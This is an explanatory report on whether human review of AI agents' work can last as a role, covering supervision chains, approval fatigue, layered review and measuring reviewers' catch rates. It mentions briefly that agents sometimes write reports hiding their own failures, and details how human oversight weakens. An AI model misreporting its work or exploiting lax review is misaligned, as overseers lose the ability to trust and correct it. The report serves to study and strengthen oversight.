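# Human review of AI agents' work: whether it can last as a professional role

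## What a supervision chain is and what it would mean for human review to last

Human review of AI agents' work means having a person check what an AI system has done before anyone relies on it. An agent is an AI system that takes actions with tools, such as running code or sending messages, over many steps, whereas a plain chatbot returns one answer to one question. Firms that use agents usually have some people set the tasks, others check the results, and others answer for all of the work. A supervision chain is the ordered set of people and systems that direct, check and answer for an agent's work.

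The usual phrase for all this is "human in the loop", which is too broad to be useful because a firm that promises one could mean any of several roles. Axios, in *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), found technology executives using it for a person who gives an AI assistant its instructions, one who takes over at key moments, such as entering payment details, and one who audits the finished work. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the phrase to separate fields. In aviation the human was there to prevent harm, in autonomous weapons to authorise an attack, and in machine learning to supply feedback for training.

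### One software change, from request to release

Suppose an online shop finds that refunds on discounted orders come out a cent short. A developer asks a coding agent to fix the fault. She is the operator, the person who gives an agent its task and steers it while it works. Before the agent starts, she reads its plan and removes a step that would have rewritten the tax module. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (2026), a study of developers doing this kind of work, calls this co-planning. It also found that developers configured agents in advance to guard against mistakes they expected.

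The agent then runs for forty minutes. It searches the code, edits nine files, runs the automated tests and corrects two of its own errors. The repair also requires changing a table in the live database, and a permission rule makes the agent wait until the operator approves. Finally, the agent opens a pull request, a set of proposed changes shown line by line so that someone can read them before they join the main code.

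A second developer reads the repair as the reviewer, the person who checks an agent's output before anyone uses it. He notices that the repair also changes how the shop rounds gift cards. He can't tell whether the finance department wants that, so he escalates the question to the supervisor. A supervisor is responsible for several agents, operators or reviewers and handles what they escalate. The supervisor settles the question with finance and approves the release. For the next day, an on-call engineer watches the refund totals, ready to roll the change back.

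Many firms have fewer people than this chain has roles, so one person fills several. Mitchell and colleagues focus mainly on this overlap. The person using an agent has their own goal and is also supposed to judge each step, grant permissions and foresee side effects. An operator who wants the refund fix out by Friday has a reason to approve the agent's work. The researchers recommend that nobody who benefits from an output should oversee it, so the refund fix would need a reviewer with no stake in meeting the Friday deadline.

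### Approval, review and monitoring

People look at the agent's work at several moments in the refund case, and what they can still do about it differs each time.

Approval is permission given before an agent takes a single action. *Agent-Native Applications* (2026) describes how the software pauses the action, shows the person some context, records the decision and resumes accordingly. Approval is the only kind of human oversight here that can stop an irreversible act before it happens. But the operator may see only one database command, and whether that command is wise depends on a plan she may have half forgotten. Requests also pile up. Mitchell and colleagues describe "approval fatigue", in which users stop paying close attention to what they approve, and *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) lists the prevention of "meaningless approvals" among its open questions.

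Review happens after the agent finishes its work. The reviewer can see the whole change, spend an afternoon on it and send it back. But if the agent has already emailed a customer or deleted a record, review will not undo it. The reviewer also depends on what the agent has left to read, and Mitchell and colleagues note that agents sometimes produce reports that conceal their own failures.

Monitoring means watching the agent while it runs, or its work while it is in use, with the power to interrupt. Someone who can only watch is not monitoring in this sense. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* describes five levels, and at the highest the user is an "observer" who can read activity logs but can take part only by pressing an emergency off switch.

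Few chains can rely on approval alone. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), approving each action becomes impossible as agents carry out longer sequences of them. It recommends matching the intervention to the action's risk and reversibility, and relaxing approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is sensible advice, but it means that as agents improve, the jobs of people in the chain shift from making decisions to monitoring.

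### What agents can do in late 2026, and why reading became the slow step

Agents are already good enough for the shift to be under way. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by September, agents at the company were handling well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities, judged results and decided on deployment. The company's November follow-up, subtitled *The jagged frontier*, showed more uneven results. According to Udinmwen's summary of its main figures, *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026), agents completed 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help and succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs, but failed at 75% of complex coding tasks in inference, the running of trained models for their users.

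Outside testers see a similar unevenness. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, judged Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 a substantial step above the earlier Fable 5.1 on verifiable tasks, where success is easy to check. Later in November, METR's Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published wider results in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, including some on tasks that call for judgement. METR's staff considered none of the models' new AI evaluations useful, and models scored philosophical arguments less well than people did, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from the research group Epoch AI in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, and none met the group's standard for an employee.

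Agents do best on work that a program can check, where a human reviewer adds little. That leaves reviewers with the questions no test can settle, such as whether a shop wanted its gift cards rounded differently.

Reviewers also have far more to read. Osmani (2026), in *Agentic Code Review*, explains why. Code review used to work because a senior engineer could read code faster than a junior one could write it. Review kept pace because writing was the slow and expensive part, not because anyone had designed it to. An agent now produces a thousand lines in less time than a person needs for a paragraph, and people read no faster than before.

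The best measure of what happens next comes from *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (2026), a study of more than 100,000 developers on the code-hosting site GitHub. Its authors matched developers who adopted AI tools with similar developers and followed both groups over time. The cumulative effect on commits (saved changes to code) was 40% with autocomplete, 140% once interactive agents were added and 180% once autonomous agents were added. At that last stage, the effect was only 50% on the number of projects and 30% on releases. The authors attribute these smaller effects to human bottlenecks further along the production chain.

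Review is an obvious candidate for the bottleneck, but the numbers are not enough to show that it is. The bottleneck could also be deciding what to build or when to ship it, and agents may save their work in smaller pieces, which would inflate the count of commits. *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (Murphy-Hill, 2026) provides more direct evidence about review. It found that reviewers at a large software company carried a heavier burden and that their role shifted towards design and intent.

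### Bainbridge's argument

The worry that people make poor overseers of good machines is much older than AI agents. *Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) is its standard statement. The paper, by Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, is about process plants, with some examples from the flight deck. Her "operator" is the person in the control room, whose job after automation resembles that of a reviewer or supervisor of agents more than that of a developer who briefs one.

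Lisanne Bainbridge's "Ironies of Automation" describes a designer who thinks people are unreliable and automates whatever can be automated. People are left with an arbitrary set of tasks that the designer could not work out how to automate, whether or not people are good at them. Broadly, they have to watch that the automatic system is working and take over when it is not.

Bainbridge cites vigilance experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens. A plant therefore needs automatic alarms, but someone then has to notice when the alarms fail. Automatic control can make problems harder to notice by compensating for a developing fault, hiding the trend until the process can no longer be controlled.

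Even a person who never got bored would face a deeper difficulty, because the owners installed the computer to do the job better than that person can. If its decisions follow rules that someone can fully specify, the computer makes them faster and weighs more factors than any human can, so nobody can check them in real time. The person can only judge whether the decisions look acceptable. But if human judgement was too weak to make those decisions, the person has no clear basis for accepting or rejecting them. Bainbridge concludes that the human monitor "has been given an impossible task".

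Taking over goes wrong for a different reason, which is that skill fades without use. An experienced operator brings a process to a new level smoothly, with few actions, while a novice overshoots and corrects. A veteran who has spent years watching may be a novice again when a fault occurs, just when the plant is behaving strangely and needs better handling than usual. Knowledge fades as well, since people recall what they use often and learn a process by acting on it and seeing the result. Operators who ran plants by hand used to arrive a quarter to half an hour before their shift to get a feel for what the process was doing, but someone called in by an alarm doesn't have that time.

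Bainbridge also raised a concern about later generations of operators, though she did not claim to have shown it. The first people to monitor an automated plant were its former manual operators, who relied on skills that their successors would have no way to acquire. A plant could therefore run well under human supervision for years while losing the skills that supervision depended on.

Mitchell and colleagues think nearly all of this carries over to agents, and sum up their case as "oversight degrades the overseer". Theirs is a position paper, and they describe the evidence specific to agents as still emerging. They reject the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that a person has to authorise while a long plan is still unfolding.

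That reply is stronger for approval and monitoring than for review. A pull request gives the reviewer something to examine, unlike a dial on which nothing happens, and it can wait until morning. Bainbridge herself ended by saying that people can be impressive problem solvers when they are not short of time. The decisions in a software change are also not fully specified in advance, so a reviewer who knows what the organization wants can check them against that. Of the human jobs, reviewing finished work is therefore the one her argument threatens least, but only while the reviewer has time to read, and a high volume of work takes that time away. Her point that skills decline without practice applies even when there is enough time, because developers who no longer write code are losing the practice that taught them to read it.

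### Three tests of a lasting role

Axios ended its survey of the phrase by suggesting that the promise of humans in the loop "could end up as just a placeholder". To judge whether that has happened to a particular job, we need to define lasting. Here, a role lasts in the full sense only if it passes three tests.

1. The post still exists. Somebody holds the job, has time set aside for it, and the work cannot go out without them.
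2. The person in it still changes outcomes. If the firm removed the reviewer and left everything else alone, worse work would reach its users. The comparison has to run long enough to take in rare failures, since a reviewer who approves ninety-nine sound changes in a row may earn the whole year's pay on the hundredth.
3. The work still needs and rewards expertise. An expert in the chair does noticeably better than a newcomer with a checklist, and the employer pays and promotes for the difference.

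A role can pass one test and fail another. An observer with an off switch may well change outcomes, but almost anyone can do the job if the instruction is to press the switch when a light turns red. Pay is also an unreliable sign. Bainbridge noticed that workers whose jobs had been reduced to monitoring insisted on high wages as the last symbol of a status that the work no longer justified.

Her paper also describes a job that can exist without serving its purpose. To keep operators attentive to a steady process, plants required them to write down the readings in a log. But she remarks that people can write down numbers "without noticing what they are". If the pressure climbed for four hours one night, an operator could record every reading and still not act. The post would be filled, but the plant would fare exactly as it would with nobody there. A trainee in the first week could also copy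 the numbers just as well as a veteran of twenty years.

The reviewer of the refund change can end up in the same position. If he has to review fifty pull requests a day, he may start to assume that code which passes its tests is correct, a shortcut that Mitchell and colleagues report among experienced developers. The refund change passes its tests because none of them covers gift cards. He approves it and the record shows a human review, but the code rounds gift card amounts the wrong way from Friday on.

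## Drawing up the chain and seeing how its layers combine

An organisation chart of the refund case would show a reviewer between the agent and the customer, but not that he had ten minutes per change and did not know what the finance department wanted. Learning that before something goes wrong requires a map of the chain's layers. A layer is any point where a person can look at the work and still affect it. For each one, the map needs to record what the person sees, how long they have, what they may refuse, and who is accountable if they miss a problem.

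### Mapping the refund case

The easiest way to start is to take one real output and trace it back from the customer to the request. People who start from the written policy tend to end up with a copy of the written policy. For the refund change, with plausible times filled in, the map looks like this:

| Layer | Sees | Has | May refuse | Answers for a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, before the run | The agent's plan | 10 minutes | Any step | Operator |
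| Operator, during the run | One database command | Under a minute | That command | Operator |
| Reviewer | Edited lines, test results | 10 minutes | The whole change | Reviewer or operator? |
| Supervisor | Questions that others escalate | Until Friday | The release | Supervisor |
| On-call engineer | Refund totals | One day | Nothing, but can roll back | Nobody named |

The chain has a hole. The gift card change appears only in the edited lines, and the on-call engineer is watching refund totals, so if the reviewer misses the rounding, nobody will notice until a customer complains.

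Asking each person to open the screen they work from shows what they see. Dividing the working day by the number of changes in the queue gives the time available for each, so fifty changes in eight hours leaves just under ten minutes per change. The power to refuse is easier to get wrong, because a reviewer can have the authority on paper and never use it. *The review that isn't there*, an article from the AI company TinyFish, describes workplaces where "returning something costs a day and approving costs nothing". A count of last month's refusals is therefore more useful than the policy. The section on testing covers how often people refuse plans and single actions.

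The last column should name one person, who should have seen the work. *The Responsibility Vacuum* (2026) argues that once agents produce decisions faster than people can verify them, nobody both authorises a decision and understands it. This can happen even when everyone follows the process correctly, and according to the paper, better models and tests only change the point at which it starts. On this argument, the firm then has to slow the agents down, give someone ownership of a whole body of work, or let the system run and accept the liability. The argument is theoretical, and the firm could also hire more reviewers for as long as it can pay them. But it gives a good test for the column, which is whether the person named reads the changes. If they never do, the firm can blame them for an error that nobody was in a position to prevent.

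Anthropic's *Building effective human-agent teams* (2026) describes an engineering team that wrote a roster of its people and agents and what each one owned, which made it easier to see who was responsible for what. Teams at the company started by reviewing an agent's work by hand, then gave it more freedom one type of task at a time after repeated successes. Some also capped the agents' daily work so that people could keep up with the review. The article promotes a product and gives no error figures. Still, a roster takes little effort to write, and the map needs redrawing each time an agent gains autonomy over a type of task, because a reviewer who used to see every change may now see only one in ten.

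### How people oversee agents in practice

A map records what people could look at, but they usually look at less. *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* gives the closest view of this difference. Its researchers, all at Microsoft, interviewed 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025, 12 of them also at Microsoft.

One developer configured the agent in advance by keeping a list of things it must never delete. Others broke tasks into small pieces that they could test separately. Once the agent was running, the developers rarely watched it. Most never looked at its reasoning, and they noticed trouble from indirect signs, such as a run that took too long. The researchers suspect that small tasks made watching seem unnecessary. If so, not watching would be riskier on longer tasks.

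Most of the checking came afterwards, and it varied with what was at stake. One developer read and approved every line, because colleagues would make decisions that relied on that developer's knowledge of how the code worked. Another let the agent "run wild" on prototypes. Fixes created more review work, since an agent asked to repair one fault might also change other parts of the code, and the developer had to review everything again.

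Besides trusting code that passed its tests, developers used three shortcuts. They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done, skimmed its summaries for anything odd, and trusted it in areas they did not know. One developer shipped a feature in Go, a programming language they had not known a month before, after reading every line and finding that it "looked legit". On a map of the chain, that developer would appear as a reviewer who saw the whole change and had time to read it.

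Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, provide a broader but less detailed study. They surveyed people who build agents and kept the 86 responses about systems in use or on trial. Their headline figure, that 74% rely on human verification, comes from only 31 responses, so it represents about 23 systems. Respondents could choose several methods, and 52% chose having an AI model judge the output, so the answers do not show that people did most of the checking.

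Of the 60 respondents who answered a question about autonomy, 68% had agents that took at most ten steps before a person intervened. The survey closed in October 2025, and the figure has probably changed since. According to the accompanying interviews, some teams already used an AI judge that scored its confidence in each response. Experts checked the low-confidence responses and a random sample of the rest.

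TinyFish points out that the survey did not compare results with and without the human step, or report what evidence reviewers had, how long work waited or how often reviewers vetoed it. The survey shows that many firms have somebody in the chain, but it provides data for almost none of the map's columns.

For behaviour at scale, the best source is Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), which analyses use of the company's coding agent, Claude Code. The product then asked users by default to approve each action. Users with fewer than 50 sessions switched on full auto-approval in roughly 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share was over 40%. Interruptions rose as well, from 5% of turns among newer users to around 9% among experienced ones. (A turn runs from when the agent starts working to when it stops.)

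Anthropic interprets this as experienced users changing their method, from approving actions to monitoring them. The most common reason for interrupting supports that interpretation, since in 32% of cases the user was supplying missing technical context or a correction. But in 17% of cases users interrupted because the agent was slow, hanging or doing too much, and in others because they had enough help to carry on alone. Experienced users may also bring harder tasks.

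The rise in interruptions may also have a more mechanical explanation. Someone who approves every action can correct the agent by refusing one, but with auto-approval on, they have to interrupt it instead. Interruptions could therefore nearly double even if the total number of corrections stayed flat or fell. The rise is also consistent with the interviews, in which hardly anyone watched agents work, because a person can interrupt one turn in eleven without looking at the other ten.

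Anthropic's data on other firms' agents show a similar pattern. People were involved in 87% of tool calls (single uses of a tool by an agent) on the simplest tasks but only 67% on complex ones. Both figures are upper bounds because the AI classifier sometimes reported human involvement where there was none. Anthropic concludes that rules should not require people to approve every action. It sells the agent and benefits from fewer approval prompts, but the finding that users turn the prompts off is still a problem for anyone planning to depend on those prompts.

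### The running example

None of these sources gives the numbers needed to calculate a layer's value, so the rest of the report uses an invented firm with round numbers. Its agents produce 200 outputs a day, of which 5%, or ten, contain a serious error. Each error that gets through costs the firm $2,000. A reviewer paid $90 an hour spends 15 minutes carefully checking each output and catches 60% of the serious errors.

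One layer of review catches six errors and lets four through. The firm loses $8,000 a day to errors, instead of the $20,000 it would lose with no review, and pays $4,500 for 50 hours of reading.

Now suppose the firm has a second person read all 200 outputs, also with a catch rate of 60%. The share of errors that gets past both is:

share through = (1 − first reviewer's catch rate) × (1 − second reviewer's catch rate on what the first missed)

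If two reviewers each catch 60% of errors and their misses are independent, the second catches 60% of what the first missed, so 0.4 × 0.4, or 16%, of errors get past both. If the second catches only 20% of what the first missed, 0.4 × 0.8, or 32%, of errors get past both. Two people reading everything then do no better than one person who catches 68% of errors.

Whether a second reviewer is worth the money also depends on the share of the first reviewer's misses that the second one finds. An independent second reviewer stops 2.4 more errors a day, worth $4,800, for another $4,500 in pay, so the layer barely covers its cost. A second reviewer who finds only 20% of the misses stops 0.8 errors, worth $1,600, and leaves the firm $2,900 a day worse off. The firm breaks even if the second reviewer finds about 56% of the misses. Nobody can calculate the share a second reviewer actually finds from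 the two reviewers' separate catch rates.

Engineers who assess the risk of human error at nuclear plants have a long-standing method for this, the Technique for Human Error Rate Prediction (THERP). Yang and Park's *Updating the Dependency Equations Proposed in THERP Using Experimental Data* describes the method's five levels of dependence between one person's failure and the next: zero, low, moderate, high and complete. The equation for high dependence puts the chance of a second failure halfway between its ordinary value and 100%. At the firm in the example, the second reviewer would then miss 70% of the errors the first reviewer missed, so the 80% assumed above is pessimistic but not outlandish.

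### Why layers weaken one another

Two reviewers who never speak can still miss the same errors because they look at the same evidence. Say that six of the day's ten errors are easy, and each reviewer finds 90% of those. The other four are hard to see in the edited lines, and each reviewer finds 15% of them. Each reviewer still catches 60% of errors overall, but both miss most of the hard ones, so nearly 30% of all errors get through instead of the 16% expected if their misses were independent. The second reviewer finds only about a quarter of what the first missed. If both also start from the agent's summary of the change, an omission in the summary misleads them both.

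Review works less well when the reviewer knows that someone else has already checked. The best evidence comes from hospitals, where a second nurse often has to check a medicine before a child receives it. In *Associations between double-checking and medication administration errors* (2020), observers watched 298 nurses give 5,140 doses in a paediatric hospital. The rules required a double-check for 3,563 of those doses. Nurses did one almost every time, but only 36 of the checks, or 1%, were independent. In 92.5% of cases the first nurse had already shared information that could influence the second.

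These required double-checks had no significant association with fewer errors (odds ratio 0.89, confidence interval 0.65 to 1.21), though the data are compatible with a modest benefit or a modest harm. Few required doses went without a full check, so the comparison group was small. Only 36 checks were independent, too few to establish how well real independence would work. The study does show that a hospital can have near-perfect compliance with a two-person rule and almost none of the independence that the rule was meant to provide. Each check took 6.4 minutes on average, or 107 hours per thousand doses.

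Responsibility also spreads out when two people sign, because each can treat the other's signature as the real safeguard. *Understanding the informal aspects of medication processes to maintain patient safety*, an ethnographic study of children's wards, found the second check "performative at best". Nurses lacked the staff and the time, and some saw no point in checking a familiar drug again. One said of an unchanged dose, "it was right on Wednesday, it's still right today". Some staff thought the rule served the hospital's need for control more than their own concerns. A software team that adds a second approver after an embarrassing release could easily get the same result.

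### Williamson's control loss

Reviewers check work against their understanding of what the firm wanted, which has also been passed down the chain. The economist Oliver Williamson analysed this problem in 1967 to explain why firms do not grow without limit. *The inevitability and irreversibility of organizational uncontrollability* (van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn, 2015) quotes his argument at length. He defined control as the fraction of a superior's intentions that a subordinate effectively satisfies. Instructions lose some of their content at each level on the way down, and information loses some on the way up.

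Williamson took the mechanism from Frederic Bartlett's experiments on serial reproduction, in which each person passes on what the previous person gave them. In one, eighteen people redrew a picture of an owl, each copying the previous drawing, and the final drawing was recognisably a cat. In other experiments, people retold passages and were often satisfied that they had kept everything important.

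If every handover preserves the same fraction a of the intent, an n-level hierarchy keeps aⁿ⁻¹ of the original. Suppose finance explains its rounding policy to the supervisor, the supervisor briefs the operator, and the operator instructs the agent. If each handover preserves 90%, then 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9, or 73%, of the intent reaches the agent. The 90% is an assumption, but such losses are easy to find. One developer in the Microsoft interviews gave the example of asking for a route from X to Y with a break at T. The agent would add T as a stop, when the code needed a new setting for the length of the break.

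The model also quantifies the drawback of closer supervision. A hundred workers need three levels if each manager supervises ten people, and four if each supervises five. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn note that a manager with fewer subordinates can spend more time with each, but the extra level adds another handover. If the three-level arrangement preserves 90% at each of its two handovers, it keeps 81% overall. The four-level arrangement has to preserve more than 93% at each of its three handovers to match that.

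Economists disagree about how far this goes. Guillermo Calvo and Stanislaw Wellisz argued in 1978 that it depends on the kind of supervision, and that hierarchies need not have a size limit if workers cannot tell when they are being checked. Van der Mandele and van Witteloostuijn reject this and cite a later mathematical refutation. The dispute has limited bearing on supervising agents, because surprise checks deal with people who slack off, whereas Williamson's loss occurs even when everyone wants the same thing but some have misunderstood it.

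His assumption that nothing later in the chain corrects a garbled instruction fits this case less well. It is reasonable if people hear only the latest retelling, but a reviewer who opens finance's original policy can compare the output with it and recover what the briefings lost. If reviewers check the code only against the operator's ticket, and the operator wrote "round down" where finance wanted rounding to the nearest cent, they will all approve code that rounds down, and adding more reviewers will not help.

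### When an extra layer helps

An extra layer is most useful when the person in it sees something that earlier reviewers did not. In the earlier example, the first developer misses four of the firm's ten daily errors. A second developer might find six of the ten, but only 0.8 of the four missed errors on an average day. A finance clerk who compares gift card totals with the ledger might find only three of the ten, but an average of 2.4 of the missed ones. The clerk would then be three times as useful as the second developer.

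When two people must check the same thing, the second should reach a judgement before seeing the first one's. *Nurses' Adherence to Double‐Checking*, a systematic review, recommends that the second nurse check the prepared dose against the original order and only then look at the first nurse's verification. For code, that means reading the original request and the change before the agent's summary or a colleague's comments. The same order works between a person and a machine. According to TinyFish, pathologists using Paige Prostate, a tool that helps them look for cancer, record a classification before the software shows its own. Without that written record, a busy department will soon skip the independent judgement.

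The extra layer should go where an agent's actions are hardest to reverse. TinyFish points out that the number of steps an agent takes is a poor guide to reversibility. A purchasing agent can spend money in four steps, while a coding agent can run for hundreds on a separate copy of the code without harm if nothing goes live until someone approves the merge.

The extra layer doesn't have to cover everything either. In the hospital study, nurses chose to double-check 416 of the 1,577 doses for which the rules did not require it, and those doses had fewer errors (odds ratio 0.71). That may be because the nurses knew which doses needed a second look, or because careful nurses check more. If the nurses did know, the firm in the example could do something similar, though the hard part would be choosing which outputs to reread. Suppose it can pick out 20 outputs a day that contain half of the errors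 its first reviewer missed. Reading those a second time costs $450. Even a second reviewer who finds only 20% of the missed errors would save $800, so a layer that loses money across all 200 outputs would pay for itself on these 20.

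## Measuring how many errors a human reviewer catches

The calculations in the last section all used an assumed catch rate of 60%. A real firm has to measure its own, but it usually has an approval rate instead, because review software logs approvals automatically.

An approval rate alone is nearly useless for measuring how many errors a reviewer catches. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users of the company's coding agent approve 97% of its requests for permission. Anthropic takes this as a sign that many users approve by reflex. That may well be true, but a good reviewer could have the same approval rate. At the invented firm, ten of the day's 200 outputs contain a serious error, so a perfect reviewer would approve 95%. A reviewer who catches six of the ten errors and never rejects sound work approves 97%. A reviewer who rejects six outputs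 at random without opening them also approves 97%, but stops only about one serious error every three days.

Comparing rejection rates for different decisions gives some indication of how closely people review each kind. Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents but only 3% of its requests for single actions, so they evidently engage more with plans. But people also reject sound plans because they have changed their minds about the task, so the 39% doesn't measure the share of errors they catch.

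### Planting known errors

To calculate a catch rate, the firm must know how many serious errors the work contained, but from ordinary work it learns only about the ones somebody found. It could have a second team audit a random sample of outputs, but most of the sample would be sound. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (Jarmak, 2026) gives the example of 100 items containing two defects, where a single miss changes the measured rate by 50 percentage points.

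A firm can get around this by planting errors. Someone adds a known error to a sound output, puts it in the reviewer's ordinary queue and records what the reviewer does. In the refund case, the planted output could be a version of the fix that passes every test but rounds gift cards down. The firm has to keep a list of planted outputs and block their release, since reviewers will approve some of them.

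How many to plant depends on the precision the firm wants. To estimate a catch rate p to within a margin m, with 95% confidence, it needs roughly

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) ÷ m²

Measuring a catch rate of 60% with a margin of ten points either way takes 3.84 × 0.24 ÷ 0.01, or about 92 planted errors. With only 20, the margin is about 21 points, so a reviewer who scored 60% might have a true catch rate between 39% and 81%. Narrowing the margin to five points takes about 369 planted errors.

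An audit would have to cover 1,840 of the firm's outputs to find 92 natural errors. At 15 minutes each, that would take 460 hours and cost $41,400, and the auditors would still miss some errors. Reviewing 92 planted errors takes 23 hours and costs $2,070, plus the cost of making them. The result applies to the team, not to individual reviewers. The firm needs about seven reviewers for 50 hours of reading a day, so each would see only about 13 planted errors. An individual score would therefore have a margin of error of around 27 percentage points, which is too large to justify cutting anyone's bonus.

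The harder problem is making planted errors resemble real ones. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to AI reviewers. Seven of the errors were missed by every system, and in all seven Litvak had deleted information instead of inserting a mistake. A firm that plants only wrong lines of code will therefore not learn how well its reviewers notice missing ones. Litvak also acknowledges that nobody knows how the planted errors compare with those in real papers. The firm's own past incidents are probably the best source of errors to copy, although they include only those that somebody eventually noticed.

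The record should also include what the reviewer objected to. *A semi-autonomous multi-agent pipeline for high-energy astrophysics research with enforced provenance* (2026) describes a test in which an AI reviewer rejected 46 planted defects, two of them for a reason other than the defect itself. A simple tally would have counted those two as catches.

*AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (2026) summarises trials of scientific peer review in which reviewers missed most of the errors planted in papers. In one, 203 reviewers found about a third of ten major errors, and 68% of them did not notice that the results didn't support the conclusions. In another, 522 reviewers found an average of 2.6 errors out of nine, and short training helped only modestly. Peer reviewers usually work unpaid and without running anything, so a code reviewer might do better. Even so, 60% is a generous assumption for a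 firm that has never measured how many errors its reviewers catch.

### Hits, false alarms and the threshold for objecting

A reviewer who rejects everything catches every planted error, so the test also needs sound outputs to measure how often the reviewer objects to them. Psychologists call a correct objection a hit and a mistaken one a false alarm, so their hit rate is the catch rate.

The astrophysics test shows how much false rejections matter. It included 69 sound changes as controls. Different AI models acting as reviewers caught between 31 and 46 of the 47 defects that reached them, and falsely rejected between 0 and 40 of the controls. The model that caught the most defects also rejected the most sound work. The developers chose it anyway, which is reasonable if an agent redoes the rejected work but less so if a person does.

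Signal detection theory separates two reasons why a reviewer might miss an error. As *Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter on the psychology of keeping watch, explains, the observer may be unable to tell the signal from its background, or may notice something but want more evidence before reporting it. The first is a matter of sensitivity. The second depends on the observer's threshold, which shifts with their expectations and with what they think will happen if they are wrong. The usual measure of sensitivity is

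d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

where z converts a rate into a number of standard deviations on a normal curve. Under the theory's standard assumptions, a reviewer can change threshold without changing d′. At the invented firm, a reviewer with a d′ of about 1.5 could produce any of these results:

| Threshold for objecting | Catch rate | False alarm rate | Errors stopped per day | Sound outputs rejected per day | Approval rate |
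|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 30% | 2% | 3 | 4 | 97% |
| Middle | 60% | 10% | 6 | 19 | 88% |
| Low | 84% | 30% | 8 | 57 | 67% |

The same reviewer, with no change in skill, can catch 30% or 84% of errors. Where sending work back is more trouble than approving it, reviewers will drift towards the top row. If a manager then tells them to be more careful, they may move down the table, and without controls, their higher catch rate would look like better reviewing. Serious errors are rare, so even at the middle row's false alarm rate of 10%, about three objections in four are mistaken, which makes reviewers unpopular.

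That false alarm rate is realistic. In *EduPanel* (2026), a study of an AI system that grades teaching videos, experts checked grades that included planted errors. They caught 44% of the errors and objected to 10% of the correct grades. They caught 29% of the errors that were two points off and 55% of those that were four points off, so anyone quoting a catch rate should say how large the planted errors were. The experts also often disagreed with a planted grade without acting on it. They revised their own ratings 21% of the time when the AI was wrong and 17% of the time when it was right. A firm should count a catch only if the error would have stayed out of the final product.

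### The study of 1,053 testers

Anthropic ran the largest test of people approving an agent's actions and published it in August 2026, when it announced that an automated check would replace permission prompts by default. A research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers, who knew only that they were taking part in a coding study. They approved or refused the agent's requests in a specially built environment. Once in each session, the researchers replaced the text of a request with a clearly dangerous command. Approving it did no harm because only the text had changed.

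The testers stopped 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands, or 13.6%. The automated check, given the same commands, stopped 937, or 89%. With this many testers, the margin of error on the human figure is about two points, so the gap is too large to be due to chance.

Anthropic also reports that the check stopped 800 commands that people approved, while people stopped six that the check allowed. The rest of the overlap follows from those figures:

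| | Check stopped it | Check allowed it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Person stopped it** | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| **Person approved it** | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| **Total** | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

The person and the check together stop 943 commands, or 89.6%, compared with 89.0% for the check alone and 13.6% for the person alone.

The person adds so little because people caught only six of the 116 commands that the check missed. That is about 5%, well below their overall rate of 13.6%, so the commands the check missed were apparently harder for people too. Even if people and the check had missed commands independently, the combined catch rate would have been only 90.5%, because people caught so few dangerous commands overall.

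Testers also stopped fewer dangerous commands as a session went on, from about 17% early on to about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the check's rate stayed flat. Anthropic doesn't explain how the vendor chose when to insert the command. If the timing wasn't random, some of the fall could come from differences between the people or tasks that generated many prompts and those that didn't.

These numbers suggest that approval is a poor safeguard, but there are good reasons not to apply them to reviewers in general. Anthropic sells the automated check and had already decided to promote it. The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if a command deleted something. They also knew they were being evaluated, which might have made them more careful or convinced them that nothing in the environment could be truly dangerous.

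Anthropic's data from real use point the same way. Among sessions that its safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those using the automated check. This evidence is less conclusive because users chose which mode to work in and an AI model graded the harm.

The study also covers only one kind of decision. The check is designed to block destructive and irreversible commands, and the test consisted of obviously dangerous ones. A reviewer who knows the finance department's policy can catch a pull request that rounds gift cards the wrong way, but the study doesn't measure how often reviewers catch errors like this, which involve no dangerous command. It also gives no false alarm rate for the testers or for the check on the same prompts, so we can't tell whether people failed to recognise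 the commands or recognised some of them and let them through. Anthropic still recommends that people review the agent's actions when it makes high-stakes changes to production infrastructure.

### Mackworth's clock

The fall in a reviewer's catch rate within a session resembles one of the oldest findings in the study of attention. During the Second World War, British airmen watched radar screens over the Bay of Biscay for the blips of German submarines. They had extensive training and strong reasons to try hard, but they missed more signals as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to find out why.

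In Mackworth's Clock Test, a simulated radar display, observers watched a pointer move in regular steps and had to report its occasional double steps. According to *Vigilance and Target Detection*, accuracy fell by about 10% after half an hour and then declined more slowly over the rest of a two-hour session. *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), a review of the research since then, reports that a telephone call, a half-hour break or feedback on performance could reduce or eliminate the decline. Urging people to pay special attention had no effect, so reminding reviewers to be careful may not help either.

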